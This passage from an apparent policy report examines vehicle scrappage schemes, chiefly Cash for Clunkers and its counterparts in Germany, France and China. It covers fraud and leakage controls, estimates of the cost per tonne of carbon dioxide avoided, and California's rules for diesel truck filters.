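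Busse and colleagues suggest that prices didn't rise because most participants would otherwise have kept their old vehicles for some time. They take this as a sign that the new-car purchases would not have happened without the programme. But participants might have bought new cars anyway and kept the old ones, which would also fit the Texas evidence. Flat used-car prices show only that the programme did not take enough vehicles off the used market to visibly affect prices.

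### Households that buy only used cars

These households could not use the Cash for Clunkers credit but still helped pay for it through their taxes. Spain's plan was more generous to them because buyers could use the subsidy for a car less than five years old if they scrapped one that was at least 12 years old.

Higher used-car prices would have added to their costs but also benefited some of them. In the example, the buyer of an old car pays the seller $80 more, so a family that sells one old car and buys another of similar value roughly breaks even. People lose money if they are buying their first car or replacing one that has failed completely. The auction results suggest that the programme caused few Americans such a loss in 2009.

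The rules for destroying the old vehicles could have imposed a smaller cost on people who still drove similar ones. Dealers had to ruin each engine by replacing its oil with a sodium silicate solution and running it until it stopped. Scrapyards could not sell the engine or drive train, so owners could not get a used engine from the scrapped vehicles. Scrapyards could sell many other parts, which may have made it easier to find a door for an old pickup, for example. The auction prices don't show what happened to repair costs.

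A permanent programme could affect used-car buyers much more. Busse and colleagues attribute the lack of a price increase partly to the programme's short life. If it had continued indefinitely, they would expect qualifying cars to sell for at least $3,500, ignoring the costs of buying and selling. Nobody would sell a car for $1,100 if they could use it to get a $3,500 credit or sell it for nearly that much to a future new-car buyer.

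The requirement to own the car for a year would slow this trade but not stop it, since someone planning to buy a new car could buy an old one a year ahead. The cheapest qualifying cars could then roughly triple in price, and the people who depend on such cars would have to pay that price. Current owners would gain, but mainly if they could afford a new car or find a buyer who could.

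## Making sure a scrapped vehicle stays scrapped

An old car that still runs is usually worth more than its scrap metal, so a dealer or scrapyard that receives one through a scrappage programme can profit by selling it to another driver. This is one form of leakage, in which a supposedly scrapped vehicle stays in use. Somebody may put the car back on the road, export it, or use its parts to keep other old vehicles running. Higher used-car prices also keep some old vehicles in use, but that would happen even without leakage.

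The share lost to leakage, *λ* in the cost formula, should be measured in years of use rather than cars, because people who divert cars will choose the best ones. If 5 of every 100 cars are diverted and each has three times the average remaining life, the programme loses 15 percent of the use it paid to prevent.

### Destroying the engine first

Before Cash for Clunkers began, officials from Germany, Texas and California, who had run similar schemes, warned NHTSA to guard against fraud. In the scheme's rules, *Requirements and Procedures for Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Program* (2009), NHTSA reasoned that a car was worth diverting from scrap mainly because its engine still worked. It therefore required dealers to destroy the engine before transferring the car.

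The agency's test centre compared four methods: running the engine without oil, drilling a hole in the block, wrecking the oil filter mounting, and replacing the oil with sodium silicate solution. It chose sodium silicate because the other methods were less effective, harder to apply to every vehicle or riskier for mechanics. The heat of the running engine dries the solution, and the solids left behind grind down the bearings until the engine seizes. Two quarts were enough for the largest engine and cost less than $7, and the procedure took about as long as an oil change.

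Suppose a pickup is worth $1,800 running and $300 as scrap. A dishonest dealer could make $1,500 more by selling it than by scrapping it. If the engine is ruined and a replacement costs $1,500 to buy and fit, that extra profit disappears. Destroying the engine therefore removes most of the reason to cheat, while paperwork only raises the chance of getting caught.

NHTSA still required plenty of paperwork. A car passed through these steps:

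1. The dealer drove it on a public road to confirm that it worked, collected proof of ownership, registration and insurance, and marked the title "Junk Automobile, CARS.gov".
2. Two reviewers checked the dealer's claim, and software looked for repeated vehicle numbers and repeat buyers.
3. After NHTSA had paid, the dealer disabled the engine and sent the car to a listed disposal facility, either directly or through an auction that could sell only to such facilities.
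4. The facility signed a certificate and reported the car's arrival to a national database of vehicle titles. It then had 180 days, later 270, to crush or shred the car and had to report that too.

Dealers originally had to disable the engine before claiming the credit. In August 2009, NHTSA let them wait until seven days after payment. Under the original rule, a dealer could disable an engine and then not be paid, and reviewers were rejecting more than 90 percent of early claims for inadequate documents. But the average claim took 30 days from first submission to payment, so under the new rule a car with a working engine could stay at the dealership for about five weeks.

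NHTSA also compromised on the list of disposal facilities. It had no time to find out which scrapyards could crush cars, so it listed the roughly 7,700 members of a programme for recovering mercury switches from old vehicles. Some were repair shops that did not dismantle cars. Dealers had to ask each business whether it could do the job, and the business had to certify that it could.

### What the audits found

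The Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Program* (2010) audited a sample of 393 transactions and found that almost 97 percent met the eligibility rules. The other 13 lacked documents such as proof of insurance, which implied about $94 million of unsupported payments across the whole programme. NHTSA replied that it had since found adequate evidence for all 13. During the programme, the agency had also relaxed its documentation rules by accepting proof of current registration, instead of proof covering the previous twelve months, if the owner could show title and a year's insurance.

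The auditors found weaker controls after the car left the dealer. Seven of the 22 disposal facilities they visited had not reported to the title database as required. One had received 357 cars from the programme and did not know the database existed. The sample was too small to give a national rate, and a facility that fails to report a car may still have crushed it.

Reporting would not have solved the problem anyway, because only 15 states were using the database fully in February 2010. Elsewhere, an official issuing a new title might never see that the car was supposed to be scrap. The programme's records also contained more than 23,000 invalid vehicle numbers for old and new cars, mostly because dealers mistyped them. If a dealer enters the wrong number for a trade-in, the database has no warning about the real car. NHTSA said it had corrected about 11,000 of the trade-in numbers. It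 also gave its list to commercial firms that sell vehicle histories and worked with customs officers to watch for exports.

Direct evidence of fraud was scarce. GAO reports that the inspector general's hotline received about 4,200 contacts, of which 23 involved potential fraud. Most of those were allegations that someone was reselling a trade-in or that a dealer had accepted a car that could not be driven. NHTSA staff carried out more than 1,000 inspections in the first few weeks, and by December 2009 the agency had found no evidence of widespread fraud. According to an agency spokesperson later quoted in the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, NHTSA had issued ten notices of violation and suspended no dealers. Nine of the cases had closed, with total penalties of $71,500.

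These figures suggest that few whole cars escaped, but they don't measure leakage. Someone who buys a cheap pickup without knowing its history has no reason to call a fraud hotline. To measure leakage, investigators would have had to trace a random sample of trade-ins. If they had traced 300 and found every one destroyed, they could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all trade-ins had survived. They would have had to begin early, because a crushed car soon becomes shredded metal that nobody can identify.

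### The cost of checking

The law called for payment within ten days of an acceptable claim, but payment took 16.9 days on average. NHTSA's contractor started with the equivalent of 38 full-time reviewers, and the agency eventually needed more than 7,000 people to clear a backlog of about 650,000 claims. During the first month, the agency also moved most of its compliance staff to processing claims, answering calls and training, so inspection work piled up.

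The inspector general's audit put administrative costs at about $90.5 million, including $9.1 million the agency still expected to spend. That is about $134 per car, or 3 percent of the average credit, and more than ECMT's figure for earlier North American programmes, though prices had risen since then. Processing claims and running the computer system accounted for 90 percent of the money already committed. Most of this spending went on checking that buyers and vehicles qualified. The sodium silicate cost less than $7 per car plus the mechanic's time, and it probably did more than these checks to prevent leakage.

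### Parts that keep other vehicles running

Salvage companies told GAO that the engine and drive train normally make up 60–65 percent of a salvaged vehicle's value. The ban on selling engines also covered the pistons and cylinder heads, so nobody could rebuild an engine from the pieces. But companies could sell the transmission, drive shaft and rear axle separately. NHTSA later gave them 90 more days to crush a vehicle, which left more time to sell its parts.

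Reusing parts saves money and materials, but it can also extend the life of the kind of vehicle the programme is meant to remove. Suppose that 30 of every 100 scrapped pickups supply a transmission that keeps another old pickup running for two more years. That adds 60 years of use. NHTSA estimated that each scrapped truck would otherwise have run for ten more years, so scrapping 100 avoids 1,000 years of use, and the reused transmissions would cancel 6 percent of that benefit. The loss would be smaller if the other owners could have found a transmission elsewhere. None of the audits estimated the actual loss.

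### Germany's exported cars

Germany did not require dealers to destroy the engine. In the summer of 2009, the Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, a professional association of German detectives, estimated that up to 50,000 cars declared scrapped had gone abroad, mainly to Africa and Eastern Europe. This was an upper estimate, not an official count, so it is evidence that police officers considered the problem serious but only a rough guide to its size.

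The government paid the €2,500 premium when a licensed dismantler certified that it had accepted the car for scrapping. The certificate didn't prove that anyone had destroyed the car. The dismantler could also profit from selling it, and an owner who had received the premium had little reason to ask what happened next.

If the estimate of 50,000 is right, about 2.6 percent of the scheme's 1.93 million cars were exported instead of scrapped. That raises the cost per car actually destroyed from €2,500 to about €2,570. If the exported cars had three times the average remaining life, the scheme lost about 8 percent of the use it was meant to prevent. Either loss is much smaller than the waste in a scheme where half the payments go to owners who would have scrapped their cars anyway. Some of the 50,000 might have gone abroad without the scheme, since Germany has long exported used cars. In those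 cases the fraud wasted the premium without adding a car to another country's roads.

### China's separate confirmation

China's current trade-in scheme requires confirmation from someone other than the dismantler. An owner who wants the scrapping subsidy must hand the car to an approved dismantling company, then apply online with the company's recycling certificate and an official certificate of deregistration. China's road traffic law also requires police to supervise the dismantling of large trucks, coaches and other commercial vehicles.

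In China, cancelling a car's registration makes the car hard to use legally, but doesn't prove that it has been destroyed. For a private car, the dismantler's certificate is still the main evidence of destruction. Police supervision is stronger evidence, but it takes officers' time and works only if they watch. Since 2019, China has also let approved dismantlers sell reusable engines, transmissions and other major assemblies to remanufacturers.

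### Old trucks that leave California

An old vehicle can also stay in use legally. California's Truck and Bus Regulation did not make owners scrap trucks that failed its requirements, so an owner could sell one to a haulier in a state with looser rules. The buyer could use it there but could not lawfully drive it back into California unless it met that state's requirements.

Resale lowers the cost of the regulation because owners recover part of their trucks' value. It also means that fewer old trucks stopped running than disappeared from California's roads. Nobody appears to have published a count of where the displaced trucks went. California's registration checks can show that a truck has left the state's register, but not whether it is now in Arizona, Mexico or a scrapyard. Researchers could trace some of the trucks by looking up their identification numbers in other states' records.

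The harm from resale depends on the pollutant. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a truck emits it. Soot mostly harms the people who breathe it nearby, so moving a truck from a crowded port to empty desert can reduce the harm even if the truck emits as much as before.

The table uses invented numbers to compare what might happen when an owner in a crowded city replaces an old truck. The old truck emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 kilograms of soot a year, and the new one emits 95 tonnes and half a kilogram. Each kilogram of soot does $300 of damage in a city and $50 in a thinly populated area.

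| What happens to the old truck | Yearly change in carbon dioxide, all places | Yearly change in soot damage, all places |
|---|---|---|
| The owner scraps it | −5 tonnes | −$2,850 |
| It adds to traffic in a thinly populated area | +95 tonnes | −$2,350 |
| It adds to traffic in another crowded city | +95 tonnes | +$150 |
| It replaces a dirtier truck in a thinly populated area | −15 tonnes | −$3,350 |

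In the last row, the buyer of the Californian truck scraps a dirtier one that emits 110 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 20 kilograms of soot a year. In that case, reselling the Californian truck does more good than scrapping it. The second and third rows assume that the old truck carries freight that no other truck would have carried, which is the worst case for carbon dioxide.

Letting old trucks leave can therefore cancel a climate programme's benefit, unless they replace trucks that are at least as dirty. A state that only wants cleaner air for its own residents benefits almost as much if the trucks move to another state as if they are scrapped. Nationally, it matters a great deal where the trucks go, and the destination of California's trucks is still unknown.

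## Pollution avoided, and what it cost per tonne

Published estimates of what Cash for Clunkers paid to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide range from $91 to more than $1,000. The studies largely agree on the vehicles' fuel economy but differ, mainly on how long the old vehicle would have kept running, how far people drove the new one, and what they would otherwise have bought.

### One trade-in, step by step

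Knittel (2009), in *The Implied Cost of Carbon Dioxide under the Cash for Clunkers Program*, worked through the calculation while the programme was still running. The base case goes as follows:

1. The old vehicle does 16.3 miles per gallon and the new one 24.8, the averages that news reports gave at the time.
2. Over 12,000 miles a year they use 736 and 484 gallons, so the switch saves 252 gallons.
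3. Burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 20 pounds of carbon dioxide, so the yearly saving is about 2.5 tons.
4. The old vehicle would have lasted another four years, which brings the saving to 10.1 tons.
5. Dividing the average credit of about $4,200 by 10.1 gives $416 per ton.

These are American tons of 2,000 pounds. The cost per metric tonne, which is about 10 percent larger, is $459.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

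| Change from the base case | Cost per ton |
|---|---|
| None | $416 |
| The old vehicle would have lasted three years | $556 |
| The old vehicle would have lasted five years | $333 |
| The owner drives the new vehicle 636 miles a year more than the old one | $462 |
| 1,564 miles more | $555 |
| 3,129 miles more | $832 |
| The programme gets credit for reducing other pollutants | $365 |

(Knittel's own table has $535 for the 1,564 extra miles, which appears to be a misprint.)

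The remaining life matters most because it is so uncertain. If it is nine years, as NHTSA estimated for cars, the cost falls to $185 per ton. If the programme only brought purchases forward by about two months, as the Texas records suggest, and owners would have scrapped their old vehicles when they made those later purchases, the cost rises to about $10,000 per ton.

Extra driving is likely because a more efficient vehicle costs less per mile and a new one is more comfortable. Some of the old vehicles had also seen little use, with participants in a poll cited by Knittel having driven them only 6,000 miles in the previous year. The saving disappears if the owner drives the new vehicle about 50 percent further than the old one. Government mileage tables suggest this is possible. A typical 13-year-old car covers about 30,300 miles in its remaining three and a half years, while a new car covers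 47,700 in its first three and a half.

But a household's total driving may not rise that much. A family might trade in a teenager's old car, give the new one to a parent and pass the parent's previous car to the teenager. The new car then covers more miles than the one it replaced, even if the family drives no more than before.

Knittel considers a cost estimate above $500 reasonable. For example, assuming four years of remaining life, 1,564 extra miles a year and credit for the other pollutants gives $506. The best case is $237, which assumes five years of remaining life, no extra driving and damage from other pollutants 50% greater than in the main estimate.

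However, the credit for other pollutants looks inconsistent. It rises from $40 per ton of carbon dioxide with three years of remaining life to $64 with five. Each additional year avoids as much carbon dioxide and as much of the other pollutants as the year before, so the credit per ton should not change. Keeping it at $40 would raise the best case to about $274.

For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office expected permits under a proposed American carbon market to cost $28 per ton. In the base case, the scrappage subsidy would match that price only if the old vehicle would otherwise have stayed on the road for nearly 60 more years.

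### Why another estimate is much lower

Li and colleagues estimated that the programme avoided between 9 million and 28.4 million tons of carbon dioxide, at a cost of $91 to $288 per ton after crediting the reduction in other pollutants. The ranges come from the upper and lower bounds of their estimate of the programme's effect on sales.

The difference from Knittel comes mainly from the amount of carbon dioxide avoided, which works out to between 13 and 42 tons per vehicle, compared with Knittel's 10. At 2.5 tons a year, avoiding 42 tons would mean retiring a vehicle about 17 years early, which is implausible for one that is already 14 years old. The credit for other pollutants explains little of the difference, since dividing $3 billion by the same tonnage without the credit still gives $106 to $333 per ton.

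The larger savings are easier to explain if the programme also changed which new vehicle people bought. Suppose a driver would have kept her old vehicle for four more years and then bought a 20-mpg sport utility vehicle, but the credit persuades her to buy a 24.8-mpg car now. The first four years save 10.1 tons, as in Knittel's example. If the car lasts another ten years, it also saves 116 gallons a year compared with the sport utility vehicle, or 11.6 tons over those ten years. Including these later savings lowers the cost from $416 to $194 per ton.

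Knittel's base case leaves this out by assuming that people would later have bought an equally efficient vehicle. Linn's *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively* gives the same explanation for why Cash for Clunkers cost about half as much per tonne as the $500 scrappage-only payment in his simulation.

It is debatable how much credit the programme deserves for the vehicles people chose. Knittel points out that people who already wanted an efficient car had the most reason to take part, and that tighter standards might have made a car bought four years later even more efficient. But Hoekstra and colleagues found in their Texas comparison that the programme's fuel economy rules moved buyers towards smaller, cheaper cars, which supports giving it some credit. The rules probably helped the climate, although they made the programme less effective as a stimulus.

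### Three national schemes compared

*Car Fleet Renewal Schemes* (Fraga, 2011) compared the American, German and French schemes of 2009 for the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. The team at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had usable records of about 2.8 million transactions. They grouped the old and new vehicles by size and age, then used official national models to estimate how far people would drive them and how much they would emit. The benefit of each scheme was the difference in emissions between the fleet with and without it, added up to 2030.

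The team put a money value on the fuel saved and the emissions and injuries avoided, and compared the total with the value of the cars destroyed. They left out the subsidy, which is a transfer.

| | United States | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide avoided | 100,000 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes | 265,000 tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide avoided per vehicle | 0.15 tonnes | 0.12 tonnes | 0.49 tonnes |
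| Nitrogen oxides avoided | 65,000 tonnes | 32,000 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes |
| Nitrogen oxides avoided per vehicle | 94 kg | 19 kg | 22 kg |
| Serious injuries avoided, including deaths | 2,800 | 6,000 | 330 |
| Deaths avoided | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Value of cars destroyed | €850 million | €3,000 million | €555 million |
| Share of that value recovered | 78% | 25% | 46% |

Carbon dioxide contributed almost nothing to these totals. The team valued it at €25–40 per tonne, but even at €200 the German saving would be worth only €40 million, about 1 percent of the value of the cars destroyed. Most of the benefit came from fewer injuries and from lower emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form smog.

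Carbon dioxide savings are small partly because the new cars will last longer than the old ones and be driven farther in total. In the American and German cases, this extra driving turned the yearly saving into a yearly increase in emissions by 2020.

The American figure still looks much too low. Fraga reports that the scheme affected 0.2 percent of the distance driven by light vehicles and that the new vehicles used 35 percent less fuel. That should have cut emissions in 2010 by about 0.07 percent, but the study gives 0.005 percent. A total of 100,000 tonnes is also about a ninetieth of the lowest estimate by Li and colleagues. The broad size classes may explain the gap, since one class covered most ordinary passenger cars. The French and German figures for carbon dioxide may have the same problem.

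The German calculation includes the value of 2 million destroyed cars but the emissions savings from only 1.66 million transactions. Using 1.66 million for both raises the share of value recovered from 25 to about 31 percent. The study also attributes every transaction to the scheme, although many participants would have replaced their cars anyway.

The American result depends heavily on the value assigned to avoiding nitrogen oxides. The team had no comparable American figure, so it used the French value of €7,700 per tonne. It notes that American emission permits implied a value of only about $1,000. At that price, the scheme would have recovered about 26 percent of the value of the cars rather than 78 percent.

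*An Assessment of Two Environmental and Economic Benefits of 'Cash for Clunkers'* (2013) reverses the ranking of the benefits, valuing the avoided carbon dioxide at $90 million and the 29,000 tonnes of avoided local pollutants at $23 million. Comparing dollar values is therefore a weak basis for ranking the American scheme above the others. The physical quantities are more useful for seeing how the rules affected the results.

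### How the rules shaped the results

The American scheme required better fuel economy, and many participants replaced a pickup, van or SUV with a car. Old American vehicles also emitted a lot of nitrogen oxides, so each replacement avoided four to five times as much of this pollution as one in Europe.

Germany accepted almost any new car. People bought more than three times as many medium-sized vehicles, a class that included sport utility vehicles, as they handed in. Fraga attributes much of the lost benefit to this shift. But it involved only about 5 percent of participants, so the modest difference in fuel use between old and new German cars probably mattered at least as much.

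France limited the new car's official emissions to 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and about 65 percent of buyers chose a diesel. Diesels use less fuel, which explains why France avoided the most carbon dioxide per vehicle, but they emit more nitrogen oxides. About 27 percent of the cars scrapped in France predated the first Euro emission standards of 1992, compared with 5 percent in Germany. France removed many of the dirtiest cars but lost most of the gain in air quality by subsidising diesels.

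The best age to target also depended on the pollutant. In the United States, scrapping vehicles that were four to nine years old avoided the most carbon dioxide per vehicle, which fits Linn's finding that the best payment falls with age. For nitrogen oxides, scrapping vehicles more than about 15 years old was better.

### Emissions from building the new car

The calculations so far leave out the emissions from making the replacement vehicle. Bieker and Mock put these at about 6 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for a petrol or diesel car. This unit counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect.

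Bieker and Mock estimated that the old cars in Germany's 2009 scheme emitted 220 grams per kilometre, including emissions from producing the fuel, and the new ones 211. Official test results had improved, but emissions on the road had barely changed. The average scrapped car was 14.3 years old and would normally have lasted about 15 years, so they assumed the scheme replaced cars one year early.

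Building the new car one year early, out of a 15-year life, adds a fifteenth of the 6 tonnes of greenhouse gases emitted in making it, or 400 kilograms. Driving it 14,000 kilometres that year instead of the old car saves 126 kilograms, so the scheme slightly increased emissions.

The result is different when the old car uses much more fuel. In Knittel's example, replacing the car four years early avoids 9.2 tonnes of driving emissions. Subtracting four-fifteenths of the production emissions, or 1.6 tonnes, raises the cost from $459 to about $560 per tonne. Bieker and Mock cite a similar estimate of about $600 per ton from Lenski, Keoleian and Bolon (2010), who counted life-cycle emissions.

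Bieker and Mock also give much higher costs based on Fraga's results: €15,000 per tonne for Germany, €8,500 for the United States and €2,100 for France. They describe the German figure as covering both the premium and the destroyed car, but all three figures match the value of the destroyed cars alone divided by the tonnes avoided. They count all of that value as a cost of cutting carbon dioxide, as if the schemes had no other benefit. The American figure is also based on the doubtful estimate of 100,000 tonnes.

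### What replaces the old car

Bieker and Mock then calculated what a new scheme would have achieved in 2020. They assumed that the owner of a 15-year-old car would otherwise have replaced it three years later with an average new car. The table shows the change in greenhouse gas emissions for three replacements, including the emissions from building the new car earlier. The efficient car has official emissions of 110 grams per kilometre.

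| Country | Average new car | Efficient car | Electric car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +1% | −28% | −62% |
| France | −1% | −10% | −92% |
| Italy | −2% | −5% | −65% |
| Greece | −3% | −12% | −39% |
| Sweden | −5% | −19% | −93% |
| European Union and United Kingdom | −1% | −18% | −70% |

Scrapping an old car early barely cuts emissions if the owner buys an average new one. Buying an efficient car instead cuts emissions most in Germany, because the average new car there emits more than in most of the other countries. How much an electric car cuts emissions depends on how the country generates its electricity.

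About 85 percent of the German electric saving comes after the old car would have been replaced anyway. Driving the electric car instead of the old one for three years saves 6.5 tonnes, or 5 tonnes after subtracting the emissions from producing the new car early. Over the next 15 years, the electric car saves another 29 tonnes compared with the average new car that the owner would otherwise have bought.

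That larger part counts only if the subsidy changed which kind of car the owner bought. A €5,000 premium costs about €150 per tonne if the owner would otherwise have bought an average petrol or diesel car three years later. If the owner would have bought an electric car at that point anyway, only the first 5 tonnes count and the cost is €1,000 per tonne.

The same problem affects electric-car subsidies generally. *What Does an Electric Vehicle Replace?* (Xing, Leard and Li, 2019) uses a model of the American car market to estimate which cars people would have bought if electric ones had not been available. In the German example, an electric car bought instead of an efficient 110-gram car saves 16 tonnes over the last 15 years, compared with 29 tonnes if it is bought instead of an average car.

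Most past schemes offer little direct evidence on this. In a review, Woody et al. (2024) note that these schemes had limited success in cutting carbon dioxide, but that most were not mainly intended to do so and ended before electric cars were widely available.

### Whether an electric-car subsidy should require scrappage

Ankney and Leard (2025), in *Should electric vehicle purchase subsidies be linked with scrappage requirements?*, used a model of how American households buy and dispose of vehicles. They expect a subsidy paid only to electric-car buyers who scrap a petrol car to produce fewer electric-car sales and smaller reductions in carbon dioxide than a purchase subsidy alone.

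One reason is that some buyers have no eligible car to hand in. Another is that those who do have one must give up its resale value. Suppose a subsidy pays $7,500 and a household has a petrol car that it could sell for $6,000. Without the scrappage rule, the household could sell the car, collect the subsidy and put $13,500 towards an electric car. With the rule, it gets only the $7,500, which is $1,500 more than it could get by selling the old car. The household may decide to keep driving the old car or buy another petrol one.

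The combined policy removes many more used cars, and Ankney and Leard find that it gives lower-income households a larger share of the benefit. The climate gain from the extra scrappage depends on what replaces the driving those cars would have done. If the household drives its other petrol car instead, the gain can be small.

These results show that a government that can afford either policy and mainly wants to cut carbon dioxide should be wary of adding the scrappage rule. However, the combined policy doesn't necessarily cost more per tonne. An earlier version of the paper predicts that it would also cost the government less in total, so its smaller reduction could still be good value.

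A combined scheme can still lead to additional sales. *Vehicle Retirement and Replacement Policy* (2018), a KAPSARC study, compares eligible and ineligible households before and after such a scheme began. It estimates that at least 54 percent of eligible buyers' battery-electric car purchases would not have happened without the subsidy. This estimate is relative to having no subsidy, so it doesn't contradict Ankney and Leard's finding that a subsidy without the scrappage rule would lead to more sales.

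Less restrictive rules could also bring in more owners. A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2024) recommends accepting used electric cars as replacements, increasing the payment for people on lower incomes, and paying it at purchase instead of through a later tax credit.

### Local air pollution and safety

Scrappage schemes are easier to justify when the aim is cleaner local air, because cars' emissions of local pollutants have fallen much more than their fuel use. Bieker and Mock estimate that replacing a petrol car under Germany's 2009 scheme cut nitrogen oxide emissions from 670 to 120 milligrams per kilometre, or by 82 percent. Greenhouse gas emissions per kilometre fell by about 4 percent before counting production.

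Helm, Koch and Rohlf (2023), in *The Effects of Cash for Clunkers on Local Air Quality*, looked for this improvement in German air quality data by comparing districts with many eligible cars to districts with few, much as Mian and Sufi had compared American cities. Air quality improved as the scheme replaced old cars with newer ones. They estimate that the deaths avoided were probably worth more than the scheme cost, even though about half of the subsidised buyers would have bought a car anyway.

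That is much more favourable than Fraga's recovery of 25 percent. Fraga's team gave each tonne of nitrogen oxides a standard value. They roughly estimated a 2.4 percent reduction in particulates from German car exhaust but left it out of the valuation. Helm and colleagues worked from changes in local air pollution, so their estimate can include harm that Fraga's method missed. At the €6.9 million per death that Fraga used for Germany, the scheme would have had to prevent about 725 deaths to cover its full €5 billion budget.

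The district comparison could overstate the scheme's effect, because places with many old cars might have improved faster even without it, as owners would soon have replaced many of those cars. Pollution also drifts across district borders, which would make the measured effect too small. Still, evidence of cleaner air supports a scheme more strongly than a calculation that assumes how far people would have driven and how much each car emitted.

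A programme can increase this benefit by operating where the air is worst. Hahn concluded from the early Californian programmes that the benefits of a programme aimed at highly polluted areas could exceed its costs, according to *Cash for Clunkers, Economics of*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem.

The safety gains also come mainly from replacing old designs. Fraga's team assumed that electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, reduces injuries in single-vehicle accidents by 46 percent. They also included gains from side air bags and a general improvement of 1 percent a year. On these assumptions, avoided injuries were the largest benefit of the German scheme, at €410 million. The team could not say whether scrapping large or small cars is better for safety.

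Scrapping old petrol cars improves air quality less than it did in 2009, because the old ones on the road now are much cleaner. Bieker and Mock estimated that replacing a 2005 petrol car in 2020, rather than three years later, would reduce nitrogen oxides by only 14 percent. Replacing a diesel of the same age would reduce them by 37 to 57 percent, depending on the standard the new diesel met. Old diesels are therefore the better target, but their owners may not need to scrap them. Bieker and Mock suggest that fitting a particulate filter or equipment to remove nitrogen oxides might achieve the reduction at a lower cost.

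## How California required filters and newer engines on old diesel trucks

In December 2008 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) approved the Truck and Bus Regulation, which applied to almost a million vehicles. It required owners of old diesel trucks and buses to fit particulate filters and later to move to newer engines. The staff report behind the vote, *Proposed Regulation for In-Use On-Road Diesel Vehicles* (Lindner, Dean and colleagues, 2008), estimated that the rule would cost $5.5 billion and that cleaner air would prevent about 9,400 premature deaths by 2025, with a range of 2,800 to 17,000.

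### How a filter traps and burns soot

The usual particulate filter is a ceramic block with many narrow, parallel channels. Each channel is plugged at one end, and its neighbours are plugged at the opposite end. Exhaust that enters one channel can leave only through its porous walls, which let the gases into the neighbouring channels but trap the soot.

The soot would soon block the exhaust, so the filter has to burn it off, a process called regeneration. Soot normally burns at about 600°C, which is hotter than most truck exhaust. A passive filter uses a catalyst to turn nitric oxide in the exhaust into nitrogen dioxide, which burns soot at roughly 250–400°C. An active filter adds heat from a fuel burner or an electric heater.

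The right kind of filter depends on how the truck is driven. A loaded tractor on a freeway keeps its exhaust hot for hours, so a passive filter is enough. A delivery truck that stops every few minutes may need an active one. Neither kind can burn the ash from engine oil, so a mechanic has to clean the filter periodically. The engine also has to be in good condition, because a leaking injector or worn piston rings can send the filter more soot or oil than it can handle. If a thick layer of soot ignites all at once, it can crack or melt the ceramic and let soot escape.

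Owners who retrofitted had to use a device that CARB had verified. *California: Diesel Risk Reduction Program*, a guide by the reference site Transport Policy, describes the requirements. To reach the highest level of verification, a device had to remove at least 85 percent of the particulate matter or bring it down to the limit for new engines from 2007. The manufacturer had to show that the device still worked after 50,000 miles or 1,000 hours and, for most of the heaviest trucks, guarantee it for five years or 150,000 miles. The warranty also had to cover any damage the device did to the engine.

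A truck driven 60,000 miles a year would exceed the mileage in the retrofit durability test after ten months, and the retrofit's warranty would run out after two and a half years. The amended regulation let owners rely on many retrofits for eight years.

Filters do almost nothing about nitrogen oxides, which are gases and pass through with the exhaust. A passive filter can even increase the share emitted as nitrogen dioxide, the more harmful of the two main kinds, and CARB limited that increase. Removing nitrogen oxides takes a separate system, selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust and uses a catalyst to turn the oxides into nitrogen and water. Most engines built to the 2010 standard use this system. That standard allows 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per unit of engine work, compared with 2.4 under the 2004 standard.

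The regulation had two stages because soot and nitrogen oxides were controlled with different technologies. Staff slides for the 2008 hearing, posted by CARB (2023), listed filters as the existing technology for soot, with thousands of retrofits already in use, and 2010 engines as the technology for nitrogen oxides.

### Which vehicles, and by when

The regulation covered nearly all privately owned diesel trucks and buses with a weight rating above 14,000 pounds. About 400,000 of these were registered in California, and another half a million visited from other states each year. Garbage trucks, city buses and most public fleets already had their own rules. Scores of truck owners and industry representatives attacked the regulation at a two-day hearing, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported, after which the board passed it 8–0.

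CARB changed the schedule before most of it took effect, after the recession had cut truck emissions by more than 20 percent. The table compares the original and revised schedules for trucks above 26,000 pounds. The original comes from Lindner and colleagues, and the revised version from a CARB compliance guide. All deadlines fall on 1 January, and "2010 engine" means an engine that meets the 2010 standard.

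| Engine model year | 2008 version: filter | 2008 version: 2010 engine | Amended: filter | Amended: 2010 engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 2011 | 2015 | None | 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | None | 2013 | None | 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | None | 2013 | 2012 | 2020 |
| 2000–2002 | None | 2014 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 2003–2004 | 2012 | 2016 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 2005–2006 | 2013 | 2017 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | 2014, if not already fitted | 2021–2023 | 2014, if not already fitted | 2023 |

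The first version of the rule required owners of trucks with 1994 to 2002 engines to upgrade directly to a 2010 engine. The amended version let most of them fit a filter and keep the truck for another eight years. It also dropped the filter requirement for about 150,000 lighter trucks, whose owners instead had to start replacing the oldest ones in 2015.

A fleet whose engines all dated from the same few years would have needed filters on every truck by the same date. CARB's *Proposed Amendments to the Truck and Bus Regulation, the Drayage Truck Regulation* (2010) therefore offered companies the alternative of putting filters on 30 percent of their heavy trucks by 2012, 60 percent by 2013 and 90 percent by 2014, in any order.

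Fleets of up to three trucks had more time. Transport Topics' *CARB Adopts Emission Rules; Truckers Decry Added Costs* reports that the board gave them a year more than staff had proposed, moving their first deadline to January 2014. Under the original small-fleet option, an owner with a single truck needed a filter on an engine from 2004 or later by that date, and so had to replace an older engine. The 2010 proposal would remove the engine-year requirement and require one filter a year from 2014 to 2016.

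A truck that ran less than 1,000 miles and 100 hours a year in California needed neither a filter nor a new engine. This exemption fits the cost formula, because a filter costs the same on a truck that hardly moves but prevents very little soot. Many farm trucks had until 2017 or 2023 to comply if they stayed under higher mileage limits. School buses needed only filters, although those built before April 1977 had to leave service.

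### One truck with a 2003 engine

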